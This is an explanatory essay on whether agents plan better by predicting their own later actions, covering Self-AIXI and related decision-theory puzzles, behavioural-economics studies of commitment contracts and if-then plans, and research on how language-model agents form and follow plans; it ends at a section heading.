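The estimate must also affect the agent's present choice. A network that only suggests sequences could match the agent's behaviour perfectly and still not affect how the planner evaluates its options. The network serves as the reviewer's q only if changing it can change which first step looks best.

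Even a value network that meets both conditions doesn't predict any particular action. A reviewer who has learned from experience that accepting tends to be worth about 5 will decline, just as she would if she had estimated q at 0.5. Her past behaviour shaped that estimate, but she couldn't use it to tell the student how likely the review is to appear, because always delivering a mediocre review could have led her to the same estimate.

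A policy network gives probabilities for particular actions, so it is a better candidate for a prediction, but only if the agent can prove it wrong. If MuZero's network gives a move a probability of 0.9 and the search selects another, the network made a poor prediction. Dreamer's network can't be wrong in this way about its next action. If it gives turning left a probability of 0.9, the machine will turn left nine times in ten because of that output, so the output is more like a decision than a forecast. The same test applies to Self-AIXI, a theoretical agent that plans by predicting its own actions, and to the plans that language-model agents write before they act.

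## Can an agent plan by predicting itself?

MuZero combines a search through possible futures with a learned estimate of how well it will play later. Theorists have studied two idealised agents that each rely mainly on one of these methods. AIXI only searches, while Self-AIXI replaces almost all of the search with a prediction of its own behaviour. Neither could run on a real computer, so they show what self-prediction does for an agent that doesn't need to save computing time.

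### AIXI and Self-AIXI

Marcus Hutter introduced AIXI in 2000 as a mathematical ideal of an agent that can learn any task. AIXI considers every environment that a computer program could simulate. It gives more weight to environments with shorter programs and updates those weights as it receives observations. To choose an action, it evaluates all the sequences of actions and observations that could follow, assuming it will take the best action at every later step. With two possible actions and two possible observations at each step, there are 4¹⁰ sequences over ten steps, or about a million.

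AIXI plans its later actions but never predicts them. Wyeth (2025) writes in *Unbounded Embedded Agency*, "For AIXI, deliberation crowds out prediction." He describes a robot cleaning up a nuclear site, where radiation in some rooms can corrupt its memory and make it misbehave. A robot that reasoned like AIXI would keep going back into those rooms, each time planning to behave properly. It would learn nothing about its later actions from its past lapses, which makes it a naive chooser despite its unlimited computing power.

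In 2023, Catt, Grau Moya and colleagues, in *Self-Predictive Universal AI*, proposed an agent that does learn from its own actions. Self-AIXI keeps hypotheses about its own policy as well as about its environment. Whenever it acts, it gives more weight to the policies that predicted the action. It uses the weighted mixture to forecast its later actions and then picks the best next action given that forecast:

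chosen action = the a with the highest Q(h, a)

Q(h, a) = sum over all π and ν of ω(π | h, a) × w(ν | h) × Qπν(h, a)

The symbols mean the following:

- h is the history, everything the agent has done and observed so far.
- a is a possible next action.
- π is a hypothesis about the agent's own policy.
- ν is a hypothesis about the environment.
- ω(π | h, a) is the agent's credence that π describes it, given the history and the supposition that it does a.
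- w(ν | h) is its credence in the environment ν, given the history.
- Qπν(h, a) is the discounted reward it would expect in environment ν if it did a now and followed π afterwards.

The original equation leaves the action *a* out of the first weight. Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues point out in *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2024) that this conflicts with the rest of the paper it comes from, which treats the action under consideration as evidence about the agent's policy.

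The reviewer could reason in the same way. Suppose she thinks she is either diligent, and writes 90 per cent of the reviews she accepts, or slack, and writes 10 per cent. Both types accept equally often, so she learns nothing about her type from accepting. If she gives each hypothesis a credence of 0.5, then q is 0.5 and accepting is worth 5, so she declines. But if she had accepted and delivered one earlier review, her credence that she is diligent would have risen to 0.9. Then q would be 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82, and she should accept.

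Catt and colleagues proved that under certain assumptions Self-AIXI's expected performance approaches AIXI's, even though Self-AIXI compares only its next actions while AIXI searches the whole future. Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025) explain in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* that as the agent observes itself choosing the best next action, its forecast comes to include such choices. Planning one step with a forecast that already includes one step of planning amounts to planning two steps, and the process repeats. Catt and colleagues also tested simplified versions of both agents, and the self-predicting one did better in three environments and equally well in two.

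### Can the agent's model of itself be right?

One of those assumptions is that Self-AIXI's own policy is among the policies it considers. Otherwise it may never learn to predict itself. This is hard to arrange because an agent that considers every computable policy is not computable, so its own policy is not on the list. Adding its policy to the list changes the mixture, which changes its forecasts and may change its policy again.

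An agent that defies its own forecasts makes the difficulty worse. Bob, the rebel in Askell's note *Does deliberation limit prediction?*, refrains from an act if the forecast gives it a probability of 50 per cent or more, and otherwise performs it. Even a forecast of 50 per cent fails, because he then certainly refrains.

Askell traces the problem to three assumptions that can't all be true: that one process can accurately predict any process, that another always defies predictions about itself, and that the second process can use the first. Computer scientists usually give up the first assumption. For example, no program can work out, for every program, whether that program will eventually stop. In Bob's case, Askell suggests that the second assumption might be false. If Bob can't help foreseeing what he will do between forming an intention and acting on it, he can never rebel against his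 own forecast.

Askell concludes that deliberation limits prediction. This conclusion is weaker than the crowding-out thesis in one way, since it is only that some choices are unpredictable, but stronger in another, since it also applies to predictions that other people make and show to the agent.

One way around the problem is a reflective oracle, an imaginary device that answers questions such as "Is the probability that this program outputs 1 greater than 0.5?", even when the program can consult the same oracle. Meulemans and colleagues explain it with a program much like Bob, which asks the oracle whether its own probability of outputting 1 is above 0.5 and then outputs the opposite of the answer. Always answering yes would be wrong, because the program would then always output 0, and always answering no would be wrong because it would always output 1.

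The oracle avoids a contradiction by answering at random when the true probability exactly equals the threshold. If it answers yes half the time, the program outputs 1 with probability exactly 0.5, which is the threshold, so the definition of a reflective oracle allows either answer. The program still does the opposite of every answer it receives, but it can't make the oracle's probabilities wrong.

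Wyeth and colleagues used reflective oracles to define a set of policies that includes Self-AIXI's own. The agent can therefore hold consistent beliefs about its own policy, as long as it can choose at random between equally good actions. An ordinary computer can approximate some reflective oracles ever more closely, but it can't compute how close the approximation is. Wyeth and colleagues don't show that the resulting agent performs as well as AIXI, because that depends on a further assumption.

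### An agent held back by its own forecast

This further assumption concerns actions the agent doesn't normally take. At any point, the reward the agent could get from there may differ from the reward it forecasts for itself. Catt and colleagues assume that, on average, this gap is only slightly larger after the worst alternative action than after the agent's usual one, which means less than about 1 per cent larger with a discount factor of 0.99. They conjecture that this holds except in some exotic cases.

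Meulemans and colleagues disproved the conjecture. Their theorem covers agents that plan a fixed number of steps ahead and rely on a forecast of their own actions after that, including Self-AIXI, which plans one step. However many steps the agent plans, there is a computable environment in which it need not converge to the best plan, even if its hypotheses include the correct description of itself and its environment. "Best" here means best according to the agent's own model of the environment, so ignorance of the environment doesn't explain the failure.

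The proof constructs a counterexample using dogmatic beliefs, an idea from earlier work by Jan Leike and Hutter. An agent with a dogmatic belief expects disaster if it departs from its usual behaviour, so it never does, and never sees evidence that would correct the belief. The counterexample uses a programming language and an environment chosen to produce this belief. The choice of language matters because it determines which hypotheses have short programs, and so which beliefs the agent starts with.

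Wyeth had already argued informally that Self-AIXI could fail, using a simpler example. An agent that swims extremely well wants to get from one island to another, but once in the water it could also choose to sink. Suppose arriving is worth 10, staying 6 and drowning 0, as in the reviewer's problem. If the agent assigns a probability of 0.5 to swimming once it is in the water, jumping in has an expected value of 5, so it stays.

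The reviewer may be right to doubt herself, because she might really prefer television on Saturday. The swimmer is wrong to doubt itself, because in the water it would compare 10 with 0 and swim. But it can learn this only by jumping in, because the good choices it observes itself making on land fit the hypothesis "I choose well everywhere except in the water" just as well as "I choose well everywhere".

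Testing a forecast can be worthwhile when failure isn't a disaster. Suppose the reviewer expects a second invitation like the first. Accepting the first is worth 5 on average, 1 less than declining. But there is an even chance that she delivers, and accepting the second is then worth 8.2, a gain of 2.2 over declining. The expected gain is therefore 1.1, slightly more than the 1 she gives up. The swimmer can't test its forecast this way, because if it drowned it could not use what it had learned.

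Planning further ahead also helps. An agent that plans two steps would treat both jumping and swimming as its own choices, and value the plan at 10. But if the agent had to drift for a while before choosing whether to swim, that choice could again fall outside its plan. Meulemans and colleagues prove that agents approach the best plan according to their own models if they keep planning more steps ahead. As they do, they rely less and less on self-prediction.

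They also become more like the robot that keeps returning to the radioactive rooms. An agent that plans all its later actions can't allow for interference with them, while one that forecasts them may lose confidence in a plan it would in fact carry out. Wyeth thinks a trade-off like this may be unavoidable.

*Universal AI maximizes Variational Empowerment* (Hayashi and Takahashi, 2025) argues that ideal agents seek control over their surroundings, using the claim that Self-AIXI comes to match AIXI. Given the theorem, that claim now needs the extra assumption about actions the agent doesn't take.

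### When knowing one's action justifies a bad one

In the five-and-ten problem, an agent reasons correctly from its own source code and still makes an obviously bad choice. The agent can take $5 or $10. It searches for proofs about what it would get from each, takes the $5 if it can prove that this pays more, and otherwise takes the $10. Consider the statement S: "If I take the $5, I get $5, and if I take the $10, I get nothing." The agent can reason as follows:

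1. Suppose that S is provable. The search will then find a proof, and I will take the $5.
2. In that case the first half of S is true, because taking the $5 does pay $5.
3. The second half is true as well, because in logic "if A, then B" is true whenever A is false, and I won't take the $10.
4. So if S is provable, S is true.

Löb's theorem, a result in logic, implies that a system that can prove "if S is provable, then S is true" can also prove S. The agent can therefore find a proof of S and take the $5. The proof contains no mistake, but its second half doesn't show what taking the $10 would have led to.

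An agent that uses probabilities has a similar problem. If it assigns an action zero probability, it can't calculate the probability of a result given that action, because it would have to divide by zero. Meulemans and colleagues therefore require their agents to assign every action a probability above zero, which they call a grain of uncertainty. This is close to the weak version of the crowding-out thesis, on which an agent can't be certain what it will choose.

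Avoiding certainty is not enough, however. Suppose the agent is 99 per cent sure that everything is normal, in which case it takes the $10 only once in 10,000 times. There is a 1 per cent chance that someone has tampered with both the agent and the money. It would then take the $10 one time in ten, but the money would be fake. The probabilities of the two ways in which it could take the $10 are:

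normal = 0.99 × 0.0001 = 0.000099

tampered with = 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.001

So if the agent takes the $10, the probability that someone has tampered with it is 0.001/0.001099, or about 0.91, so taking the $10 is worth only about $0.90. The agent therefore takes the $5, which fits its belief that it normally takes the $5.

Wyeth tried to prove that an agent will do nearly as well as possible if it is almost sure that it will keep choosing the best next action. The proof has a gap, which Wyeth has since acknowledged, because the agent may undervalue actions it doesn't take. In the example, the agent is 99 per cent confident that all is well, but only 9 per cent confident when it supposes that it takes the $10, which is the case where it needs the confidence. Wyeth leaves open what would happen if an agent read its own code and became almost certain of its next action.

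The strong crowding-out thesis would rule out this calculation, because the agent would have no credence that it will take the $10. But the agent doesn't need to give up that credence. It can instead refuse to treat its choice as evidence of tampering, as causal decision theory recommends. The chance of tampering then stays at 1 per cent whatever the agent does, so taking the $10 is worth $9.90. This case fits well with Joyce's view that an agent may have act credences without basing its choice on them.

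### Predicting oneself and others together

Self-AIXI would also avoid this mistake. It keeps its beliefs about itself separate from its beliefs about the environment, so its own action can't be evidence that the money is fake. Meulemans and colleagues drop this separation in what they call embedded Bayesian agents. Each of these agents' hypotheses describes a whole universe, including the agent, and the agent revises its credences in these universes after each action it takes and each observation it makes.

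This is an advantage when other agents resemble it. In the twin prisoner's dilemma, an AI agent plays one round against an exact copy of itself, and each must cooperate or defect without seeing the other's choice. The agent's rewards are:

| | The copy cooperates | The copy defects |
|---|---|---|
| The agent cooperates | 2 | 0 |
| The agent defects | 3 | 1 |

If the agent treats the copy's choice as independent of its own, defecting is better by 1 whatever the copy does. But an embedded agent treats its own choice as evidence about the copy's. Let s be the probability that they choose alike. Then

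value of cooperating = 2s

value of defecting = s + 3(1 − s) = 3 − 2s

Cooperating is better when s is above 0.75. With an exact copy, s is 1, so the agent compares 2 with 1 and cooperates. This is evidential reasoning, but a causal decision theorist would still defect.

Real agents are rarely exact copies of each other, but they may share a design or have learned similar solutions to similar problems. Meulemans and colleagues argue that an agent that favours simple hypotheses will give weight to such similarities, because two copies of one program are simpler to describe than two different programs. The agent can then use its model of itself to predict what a similar agent will do in a situation new to both.

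An agent with separate beliefs about itself and its environment can also learn to cooperate in a repeated version of the game, but only if it believes that its environment copies its moves, so that cooperating causes the other player to cooperate. This belief is false because both players choose at the same time.

Some embedded agents plan all their later actions, as AIXI does. They still forecast their own behaviour, and the forecast becomes accurate under suitable conditions, but they ignore it when they choose. So they have credences about their own acts that play no part in ranking their options, as Joyce's view allows. In the twin's case, the agent needs the conditional credence that the copy will cooperate if the agent does, which the crowding-out thesis allows.

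### Actions as beliefs that make themselves true

All these agents compare the values of their actions in a separate step. A 2026 proposal about language models is an attempt to do without that step. It defines an action as something that becomes more likely when the agent believes it will happen. If I reach for a glass of water whenever I believe I will, reaching for it is one of my actions. A goal is something the agent expects to happen but that won't happen unless the agent acts, such as no longer being thirsty. Tomorrow's sunrise isn't a goal, because it will happen whatever the agent does.

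This definition resembles Velleman's early view of intention and has similar difficulties. My belief that I will soon have drunk some water may also make itself true, so the definition needs a further rule to separate actions from their results. It also excludes most long-term goals, because an outcome the agent doesn't expect can't be her goal. For example, a young athlete may train for years to win an Olympic medal while thinking she is unlikely to win one.

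The proposal's tentative answer is that she has a strong bias towards believing she will win. Her other beliefs, including those about her training and diet, adjust to fit that belief. No full mathematical model of this exists yet, and it is unclear how to tell such a bias from simple overconfidence.

The definition also doesn't explain how an agent should choose between two self-fulfilling beliefs. Whether the reviewer believes she will accept or decline, she will do what she believes, so accuracy gives her no reason to prefer either belief. Self-AIXI would choose by comparing 10q with 6, but a pure predictor needs a bias to choose, and a bias towards accepting could lead her to accept even when q is low.

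## Do people who foresee their lapses plan better?

Self-AIXI can miss a good plan because it underestimates its chance of carrying the plan out. People usually err in the other direction, expecting to exercise, save and quit smoking more than they do. Economists have measured these errors and offered people ways to commit to their plans in advance. Their results bear on whether people keep to their plans without outside help and whether those who foresee their lapses choose better first steps.

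### What wanting a penalty implies

Suppose the reviewer can sign a contract that makes her pay 4 if she doesn't write the review and gives her nothing extra if she does. If she were certain to write it, the contract would be pointless. If only illness could stop her, the penalty would make a bad outcome worse without preventing it. She has a reason to sign only if she wants to write the review now but thinks she may later choose not to, and thinks the penalty would change that choice.

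She therefore needs two forecasts, one with the contract and one without. *When Commitment Fails* (John, 2018) gives the example of someone who tells her friends she will run a marathon. She has to judge whether the fear of embarrassment will overcome her laziness, because if it doesn't, she will end up embarrassed and no fitter.

A person who knows only part of the truth about herself is most at risk. Suppose the reviewer's chance of writing is 0.5 without the contract and 0.7 with it. Accepting the invitation and signing is then worth

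10 × 0.7 − 4 × 0.3 = 5.8

so she should still decline and get 6. But if she thinks the contract would raise her chance to 0.9, she values accepting at 8.6, and so she signs and accepts. With an accurate forecast she might have looked for a larger penalty. If a penalty of 8 raised her chance to 0.95, accepting would be worth 9.1.

*Who Chooses Commitment?* (Carrera, Royer and colleagues, 2019) compares how people want to behave, how they expect to behave and how they actually behave. A naive person expects to behave as she wants to, while a sophisticated person correctly predicts her lapses. If someone is only partly aware of her self-control problem, all three differ. All three would be the same for a resolute chooser who always carried out her plans.

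### How far people's forecasts miss

Gyms are useful for measuring forecasts because they record every visit. In *Paying Not to Go to the Gym*, DellaVigna and Malmendier followed 7,752 members of three health clubs in New England over three years. Members who chose a monthly contract costing more than $70 went 4.3 times a month on average. They paid over $17 a visit, although a ten-visit pass would have cost $10 a visit.

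A sophisticated person might choose the monthly contract deliberately, because a visit feels free once she has paid. That could explain the high price per visit, but not why members let more than two months pass, on average, between their last visit and cancelling. DellaVigna and Malmendier think overconfidence is the most likely explanation, though they accept that pressure from sales staff could explain most of the pattern. They also asked 48 gym-goers shopping in a Californian mall how often they would go next month. Their forecasts averaged 9.5 visits, compared with 4.2 in the records of the clubs studied, but the people surveyed were not members of those clubs.

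Carrera and colleagues compared forecasts and visits at a single gym, in the American Midwest. Its 1,248 participants forecast their visits over the next four weeks, both without a reward and with rewards of different sizes for each visit. The researchers then assigned rewards largely at random and counted visits:

| | Average forecast | Average visits |
|---|---|---|
| No reward | 11.5 | 7.2 |
| $7 a visit | 17.7 | 13.3 |

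On average, participants mispredicted how many visits they would make, but they accurately predicted the effect of the $7 reward. They expected it to add 6.2 visits, and it added 6.1.

This matters because different decisions depend on different forecasts. If the reviewer believes that q, her chance of writing, is 0.7 when it is really 0.5, she will accept the invitation when she should decline. But if she has already accepted and is considering a bet that costs her 1 and raises her chance by 0.2, the error does no harm, because the bet gains her 10 × 0.2 − 1 = 1 whether she starts from 0.5 or 0.7. The error does matter for a penalty contract, because the less likely she thinks she is to fail, the smaller the penalty she expects to pay.

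The researchers did not pay participants for accurate forecasts. If they had, someone who wanted to exercise more could have given a high forecast on purpose, to motivate herself to make it true. Spohn's argument about bets on one's own acts rests on the same problem, but here the problem affects a later choice.

Participants did foresee part of the problem. They expected to earn about $13 if they received $1 per visit, since they predicted about 13 visits, yet they valued this reward at $18.30 on average. They seem to have been willing to pay for the motivation as well as the money. Some may have just liked the idea of a reward, since even people who expected it not to increase their visits overvalued the $1 offer. When Carrera and colleagues exclude that offer, they calculate that participants would pay about $1.78 for each extra visit they could get themselves to make.

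They then fitted a model of present bias like O'Donoghue and Rabin's. The average participant multiplied future benefits by 0.55 but expected to multiply them by 0.84, so she foresaw (1 − 0.84)/(1 − 0.55), or about 36 per cent, of her own bias. The exact figure depends on the model, but the finding that participants foresaw only part of their bias does not. On average, participants' goals were about three visits higher than their forecasts, and their forecasts were about four visits higher than the number they made.

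These results count against the idea that people can rely on a goal to settle what they will do. They are weaker evidence against Bratman's view, because a goal of 15 visits is not yet a plan to keep particular evenings free.

### What happens when people bind themselves

Several experiments have offered people a contract that can only restrict or penalise them. In *Tying Odysseus to the Mast*, Ashraf, Karlan and Yin worked with a bank in the Philippines to offer 710 of its current and former clients a savings account that restricted withdrawals. In *Put Your Money Where Your Butt Is*, Giné, Karlan and Zinman (2010) offered smokers an account in which to deposit money for six months. Smokers who accepted then took a urine test for nicotine, and those who failed lost the money to charity.

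John tested two accounts with 913 people in low-income areas of the Philippines. One was the same kind of locked account that Ashraf and her colleagues had offered. The other required regular deposits, and clients chose for themselves the penalty they would pay if they fell three deposits behind. The table combines these results with figures that John collected from the two earlier studies:

| Contract | Share who took it | Average effect of the offer | Share of takers who didn't follow through |
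|---|---|---|---|
| Locked account (Ashraf and colleagues) | 28% | Savings rose by 81% | 50% made no deposit after the first |
| Smoking deposit (Giné and colleagues) | 11% | 3 points more likely to pass the test | 66% failed the test |
| Locked account (John) | 42% | Savings rose by 148 pesos | 79% made no deposit after the first |
| Regular deposits with a penalty (John) | 27% | Savings rose by 429 pesos | 55% defaulted |

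The effects are averages over everyone who received an offer, including the majority who refused. If the smoking contract helped only those who signed it, their chance of passing must have risen by about 3/0.11, or 27 percentage points. The effect persisted in surprise tests after a year. Giné and colleagues disclose that Karlan was president of stickK.com, a company that offers commitment contracts, and that Zinman sat on its research advisory board.

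So the contracts changed behaviour, which means many of the people who signed would not have done as well on their plans alone. But most of those who signed also misjudged what the contract would do for them, or had bad luck. The timing of defaults in John's data helps distinguish misjudgement from bad luck. If people default because of illness or lost income, defaults should be spread over the life of the contract, but 35 of the 63 clients who defaulted stopped immediately after the opening deposit. Most of the others who signed completed every payment. Many clients may have chosen penalties too small to overcome their lack of self-control, an explanation John thinks the data support.

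John also tried to measure who foresaw the problem. She asked people to imagine having ten restaurant vouchers to use over two years, then asked how many they would ideally use in the first year and how many they would be tempted to use. A large gap suggests a person expects temptation. John counted this as self-knowledge only for people whose choices between sums of money at different dates also showed present bias. By this measure, clients with more self-knowledge were less likely to sign, but those who did sign chose higher penalties and defaulted less. This is some of the most direct evidence that people who foresee their lapses plan better, though the measure is indirect and combines answers about meals with choices about money.

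### Workers who set themselves targets

*Self-Control at Work* (Kaur, Kremer and Mullainathan, 2015) reports a 13-month study of data-entry workers in India, who had much more practice. They earned a fixed rate for each accurate entry, and on randomly chosen days they could set themselves a target. If they reached it they earned the usual rate, but if they missed it they earned half the rate for the whole day. They could avoid this risk by setting no target, yet they set one 36 per cent of the time. Workers who set a target produced about 6 per cent more, as much as an 18 per cent rise in the rate would have achieved.

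The experiment also measured each worker's self-control separately, by how much her output rose as payday approached. The researchers randomly assigned workers to different paydays, and output was 8 per cent higher on payday than at the start of the pay week. A worker whose effort depends heavily on how soon she will be paid probably has more trouble working for a distant reward. Workers with a larger payday effect were 49 per cent more likely to set targets, and this link grew stronger with experience. Many workers tried targets out at first, but after two months, those with a large payday effect were 20 percentage points more likely to set them than those with a small one.

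In theory, someone with present bias should be keener to bind herself the evening before than on the morning of the work, but the workers chose targets about equally often at both times. Kaur and colleagues suggest this was because workers were unsure in the evening how long their commute would take or how fast the network would be. When there was little such uncertainty, workers did choose targets more often the evening before.

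The workers may have learned to set targets without learning to forecast their own behavior. A worker who notices that she earns more on days with a target can keep setting targets without predicting how hard she would work otherwise. MuZero's value network similarly learns to estimate how well things tend to go without predicting any particular action.

### People who commit in both directions

Carrera and colleagues mainly challenge the assumption that a person who takes a commitment contract knows she has a self-control problem. They offered gym members a choice between $80 for certain and $80 only if they made at least 12 visits in four weeks, and 49 per cent chose the conditional payment. They also offered the same choice with the condition changed to 11 visits or fewer, and 31 per cent chose the conditional payment.

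Some people might have good reasons to exercise less, but the same person can't sensibly want to commit to both more gym visits and fewer. Yet 43 per cent of those who chose the contract for more visits also chose the one for fewer, and members who took one contract were more likely than others to take the other. Carrera and colleagues think that some participants misjudged what the contracts were worth and that others felt some pressure to say yes.

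Even random mistakes can make a rare preference look common. Suppose that only 5 per cent of people really want a contract, and that everyone makes the wrong choice 10 per cent of the time. The share who take it is then

0.05 × 0.9 + 0.95 × 0.1 = 0.14

so nearly three times as many people take the contract as want it.

The researchers also showed some participants a graph of their own past visits and told them that earlier participants had overestimated their future attendance by about one visit a week. These participants' forecasts became lower and more accurate, and the share choosing contracts for more visits fell by 8 percentage points. But the amount they would pay for per-visit rewards beyond what they expected to earn from them rose.

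This makes sense if a person sees more clearly that she may fall short. With a reward per visit, missing one visit costs her only that visit's reward. With the $80 contract, making 11 visits instead of 12 costs her the whole $80. The 12-visit contract raised average attendance by 3.5 visits among those who wanted and received it, but 35 per cent of them still missed the target. The model implies that those who took the contract were worse off by $18.69 on average, counting both the money they lost and the effort of the extra visits.

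The finding about take-up has several possible replies:

- **More than half of those who chose the contract for more visits did not choose the one for fewer.** They may have wanted it for good reasons. But even in this group, choosing the contract was not linked to how much people would pay to change their behaviour.
- **The participants were risking money the researchers had given them.** In the earlier studies of penalty contracts that Carrera and colleagues list, an average of 47 per cent of people accepted when the money came from the researchers, and 22 per cent when it was their own. People may choose more carefully when they have more to lose.
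- **The gym members chose once, while the Indian workers chose repeatedly.** The workers' choices came to match their payday effects only with practice, so a single choice may be a poor test of what people can learn.

The last reply is the strongest because there is evidence of improvement to support it. But it also implies that part of the challenge is right, because first-time choices are weak evidence of self-knowledge. We therefore can't infer from the high take-up in the savings studies how many people foresaw their lapses. John's clients could also have had other reasons, such as keeping money away from relatives who might ask for it.

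### Plans that work without a forecast

Psychologists have tested a simpler aid, the if-then plan or implementation intention, which involves no penalty and no estimate of q. It links a situation to an action, as in "if it is nine o'clock on Saturday, I will open the paper". Peter Gollwitzer proposed that the situation then prompts the action, so the person doesn't have to decide again. This is close to what Bratman says plans do.

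Gollwitzer and Paschal Sheeran's 2006 meta-analysis, *Implementation Intentions and Goal Achievement*, combined 94 tests and found an average benefit of 0.65 standard deviations, enough to move an average person above about three-quarters of those who had made no such plan. A 2024 meta-analysis by Sheeran, Olivia Listrom and Gollwitzer covered 642 tests and again found benefits.

Effects on everyday behaviour can be much smaller. When Katherine Milkman and colleagues (2011) prompted employees to write down the date and time they would get a flu vaccination, the share who got one rose by about four percentage points, from roughly a third. In *The Limits of Simple Implementation Intentions* (2018), Carrera and her colleagues asked gym members to plan the days and times of their visits, but the plans did not noticeably increase attendance. Unlike a vaccination, which takes one visit, regular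 exercise requires a person to follow her plan repeatedly.

If-then plans support the view that a plan can change a later choice without the planner predicting it. The reviewer has to think about when she will be free and what might distract her, but she needn't ask how likely she is to give in. However, such plans make action more likely, not certain. Most employees who received Milkman's prompt still went unvaccinated. The reviewer should make the plan, but she still needs some estimate of q to decide whether to accept the invitation or arrange for a colleague to step in.

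### An experiment to separate forecasting from settling

None of these studies shows whether people choose better because they predict what they will do later or because they decide it in advance. Someone who makes a firm plan usually becomes more confident of carrying it out, so an experiment would have to vary plans and predictions separately.

Researchers could offer people a choice like the reviewer's, between a guaranteed payment of 6 and a task that pays 10 if they finish it later and nothing if they don't. They would show a random half of the participants their own record on similar tasks, and ask a random half of each group to make an if-then plan. They would also assign the task to some participants regardless of their choice, to learn whether those who declined it would have finished.

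Suppose that half of the participants finish without a plan. If seeing their record leads more of them to decline, they earn more on average even though they are no better at finishing. That gain would show the value of a forecast alone. If making a plan raises the share who finish to 80 per cent, the task becomes worth 8, and planners who accept without consulting their record do well.

The group that both plans and sees its record would be the most informative. If its members still rely on their old rate of 50 per cent, they will turn down a task worth 8, and the forecast will have hurt them. But if the plan makes people more confident without helping them finish, those who trust the plan will accept a task worth only 5. The researchers should ask only some participants to state a probability, because being asked might change what people do.

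## Do language-model agents foresee and follow their own plans?

It is hard to change a person's forecast of what she will do without also changing her plan. Language-model agents are easier to study because researchers can read their plans, copy the agents mid-task, and sometimes examine their internal workings.

A language model writes text one word or part of a word at a time, and an agent built on one acts by writing commands. Information about the agent's later actions can take several forms. The model's internal activity may encode words it hasn't written yet. Its context, the text it receives as input before each step, may contain a written plan. The agent may also write a forecast, such as "I will run the tests before I submit". Only the forecast is plainly a self-prediction. A written plan can work like an intention in Bratman's sense, because it can shape later steps whether or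 not the agent expects to follow it.

### Words chosen in advance

In 2025, researchers at Anthropic studied how the company's language model Claude 3.5 Haiku writes rhyming couplets. They gave it a line ending in "grab it", and it wrote a second line ending in "rabbit". The researchers found that features (patterns of internal activity that represent particular concepts) for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line.

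The researchers then suppressed the feature for "rabbit", and the model ended the line with "habit" instead, choosing different words to lead up to it. When they inserted "rabbit" or "green" at the line break in 25 other poems, the model ended its line with the inserted word 70 per cent of the time. In the carrot poem, such changes had an effect only when made at the line break. The researchers found planned words in about half of the poems they examined, either because their method missed some or because the model doesn't always plan.

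This is good evidence that the model can settle on a word and write towards it, but it doesn't show that the model predicts what it will write. Changing the feature for "rabbit" changed the line, so in that respect the feature is more like a decision than a weather forecast, which has no effect on the weather. Joyce would say that a belief can also make itself true, but the experiment doesn't require us to call the feature a belief.

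Other researchers use probes, which are simple programs trained to read information from a model's internal states. *Emergent Response Planning in LLMs* (2025) trained probes on a model's states after it had read a prompt but before it began to answer. The probes could predict the length of the answer, the number of reasoning steps, a choice of character in a story and the model's final answer to a multiple-choice question. But the probes' success doesn't show that the model itself foresees these things, just as a doctor's ability to predict from a patient's blood pressure that she is about to faint doesn't show that the patient foresees it.

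*Where's the Plan?* (2026) warns that a flexible enough probe can score well by memorising its training examples. Even when the information is there, the model may not use it. The study tested this by patching, or copying internal states from one run into another to see whether the output changes. In most of the models tested, including Llama 3 models with up to 70 billion parameters, the line break carried information about the rhyme, but the model relied on the last word of the previous line instead.

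*What's the Plan?*, a separate study, did change rhymes and answers in many models by steering their internal states. The two results may be compatible, since strong steering could change the output even if the model normally produces its rhyme another way.

### Planning first or deciding step by step

Many agents decide one step at a time, by reading the latest result, reasoning briefly and acting. Others write a plan first and keep it in their context. In *Learning When to Plan*, Paglieri, Cupiał and colleagues (2025) varied how often an agent planned in two games, a survival game called Crafter and a game that involved searching a network of locations. The agent did best when it planned every few steps, and worse when it never planned or planned before every action. In the search game, the agent that planned before every action also retraced its steps the most. This fits Bratman's view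 that plans are useful partly because they resist reconsideration.

Paglieri and colleagues also trained a smaller model to imitate 1,024 recorded games. A version trained on the actions and the plans behind them got further in the game than one trained on the same actions alone. A plan can make the next action easier to learn by giving a reason for it, even if the model has no view about whether it will follow the plan.

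After further training by trial and error, the planning agent could also follow plans that people wrote for it. With these plans it completed Crafter by collecting diamonds, which it never did without them. *Plan-and-Act* (2025) uses one component to write plans for web tasks and another to carry them out. In both cases the plan comes from a person or a separate component, so its usefulness can't depend on the acting agent having predicted its own actions.

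The largest comparison, *From Plan to Action* (Liu, Dehghan and colleagues, 2026), examined 21,120 attempts by coding agents to fix software bugs. The agents' standard plan, written by programmers, was to find the relevant code, write a test that reproduces the bug, change the code and check the result. All four models fixed fewer bugs without this plan, and the drop was largest for DeepSeek-R1, which had followed it least closely. A plan can apparently help an agent that often departs from it, unlike a forecast, which is of little use if it is usually wrong.

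An incomplete plan could be worse than none. When Liu and colleagues left out the plan's instruction to check the result, GPT-5 mini did much worse, apparently because it submitted faulty changes that it would otherwise have caught. The evidence from DeepSeek-R1 is less clear, because changing the plan also led the model to write commands in the wrong format, which ended many of its attempts.

### Enforcing the plan

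Oota, Herrera and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?*, compared agents that have a plan in their context with agents whose software makes them work through it. These are the success rates for one model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, on simulated household tasks and on software repairs:

| How the agent worked | Household tasks | Software repairs |
|---|---|---|
| Step by step, without a plan | 44% | 38% |
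| With a plan in its context, not enforced | 48% | 36% |
| Software enforced a fixed plan | 56% | 37% |
| Software enforced a plan but let the agent revise it after each step | 63% | 40% |
| Software divided the task into subgoals and assigned them to workers | 84% | 44% |
| Software ran several plans and kept the best result | 92% | 40% |

Enforcing a fixed plan added only 8 points on the household tasks and 1 on the repairs over putting a plan in the agent's context. Most of the improvement came from methods that also divide up the work or allow several attempts, though Oota and colleagues attribute the largest gains to executing plans properly. The method that ran several plans had more chances to succeed than the others, and the subgoal method reached 96 per cent on the household tasks when it could retry three times.

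A language model graded the written plans for quality, and its grades had almost no correlation with success on the household tasks.

None of these methods requires the agent to forecast its own choices. When software enforces each step, the agent no longer chooses whether to continue. This is closer to precommitment than to prediction, though the designer still has to judge whether the agent would have followed the plan unaided.

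### How often agents depart from their plans

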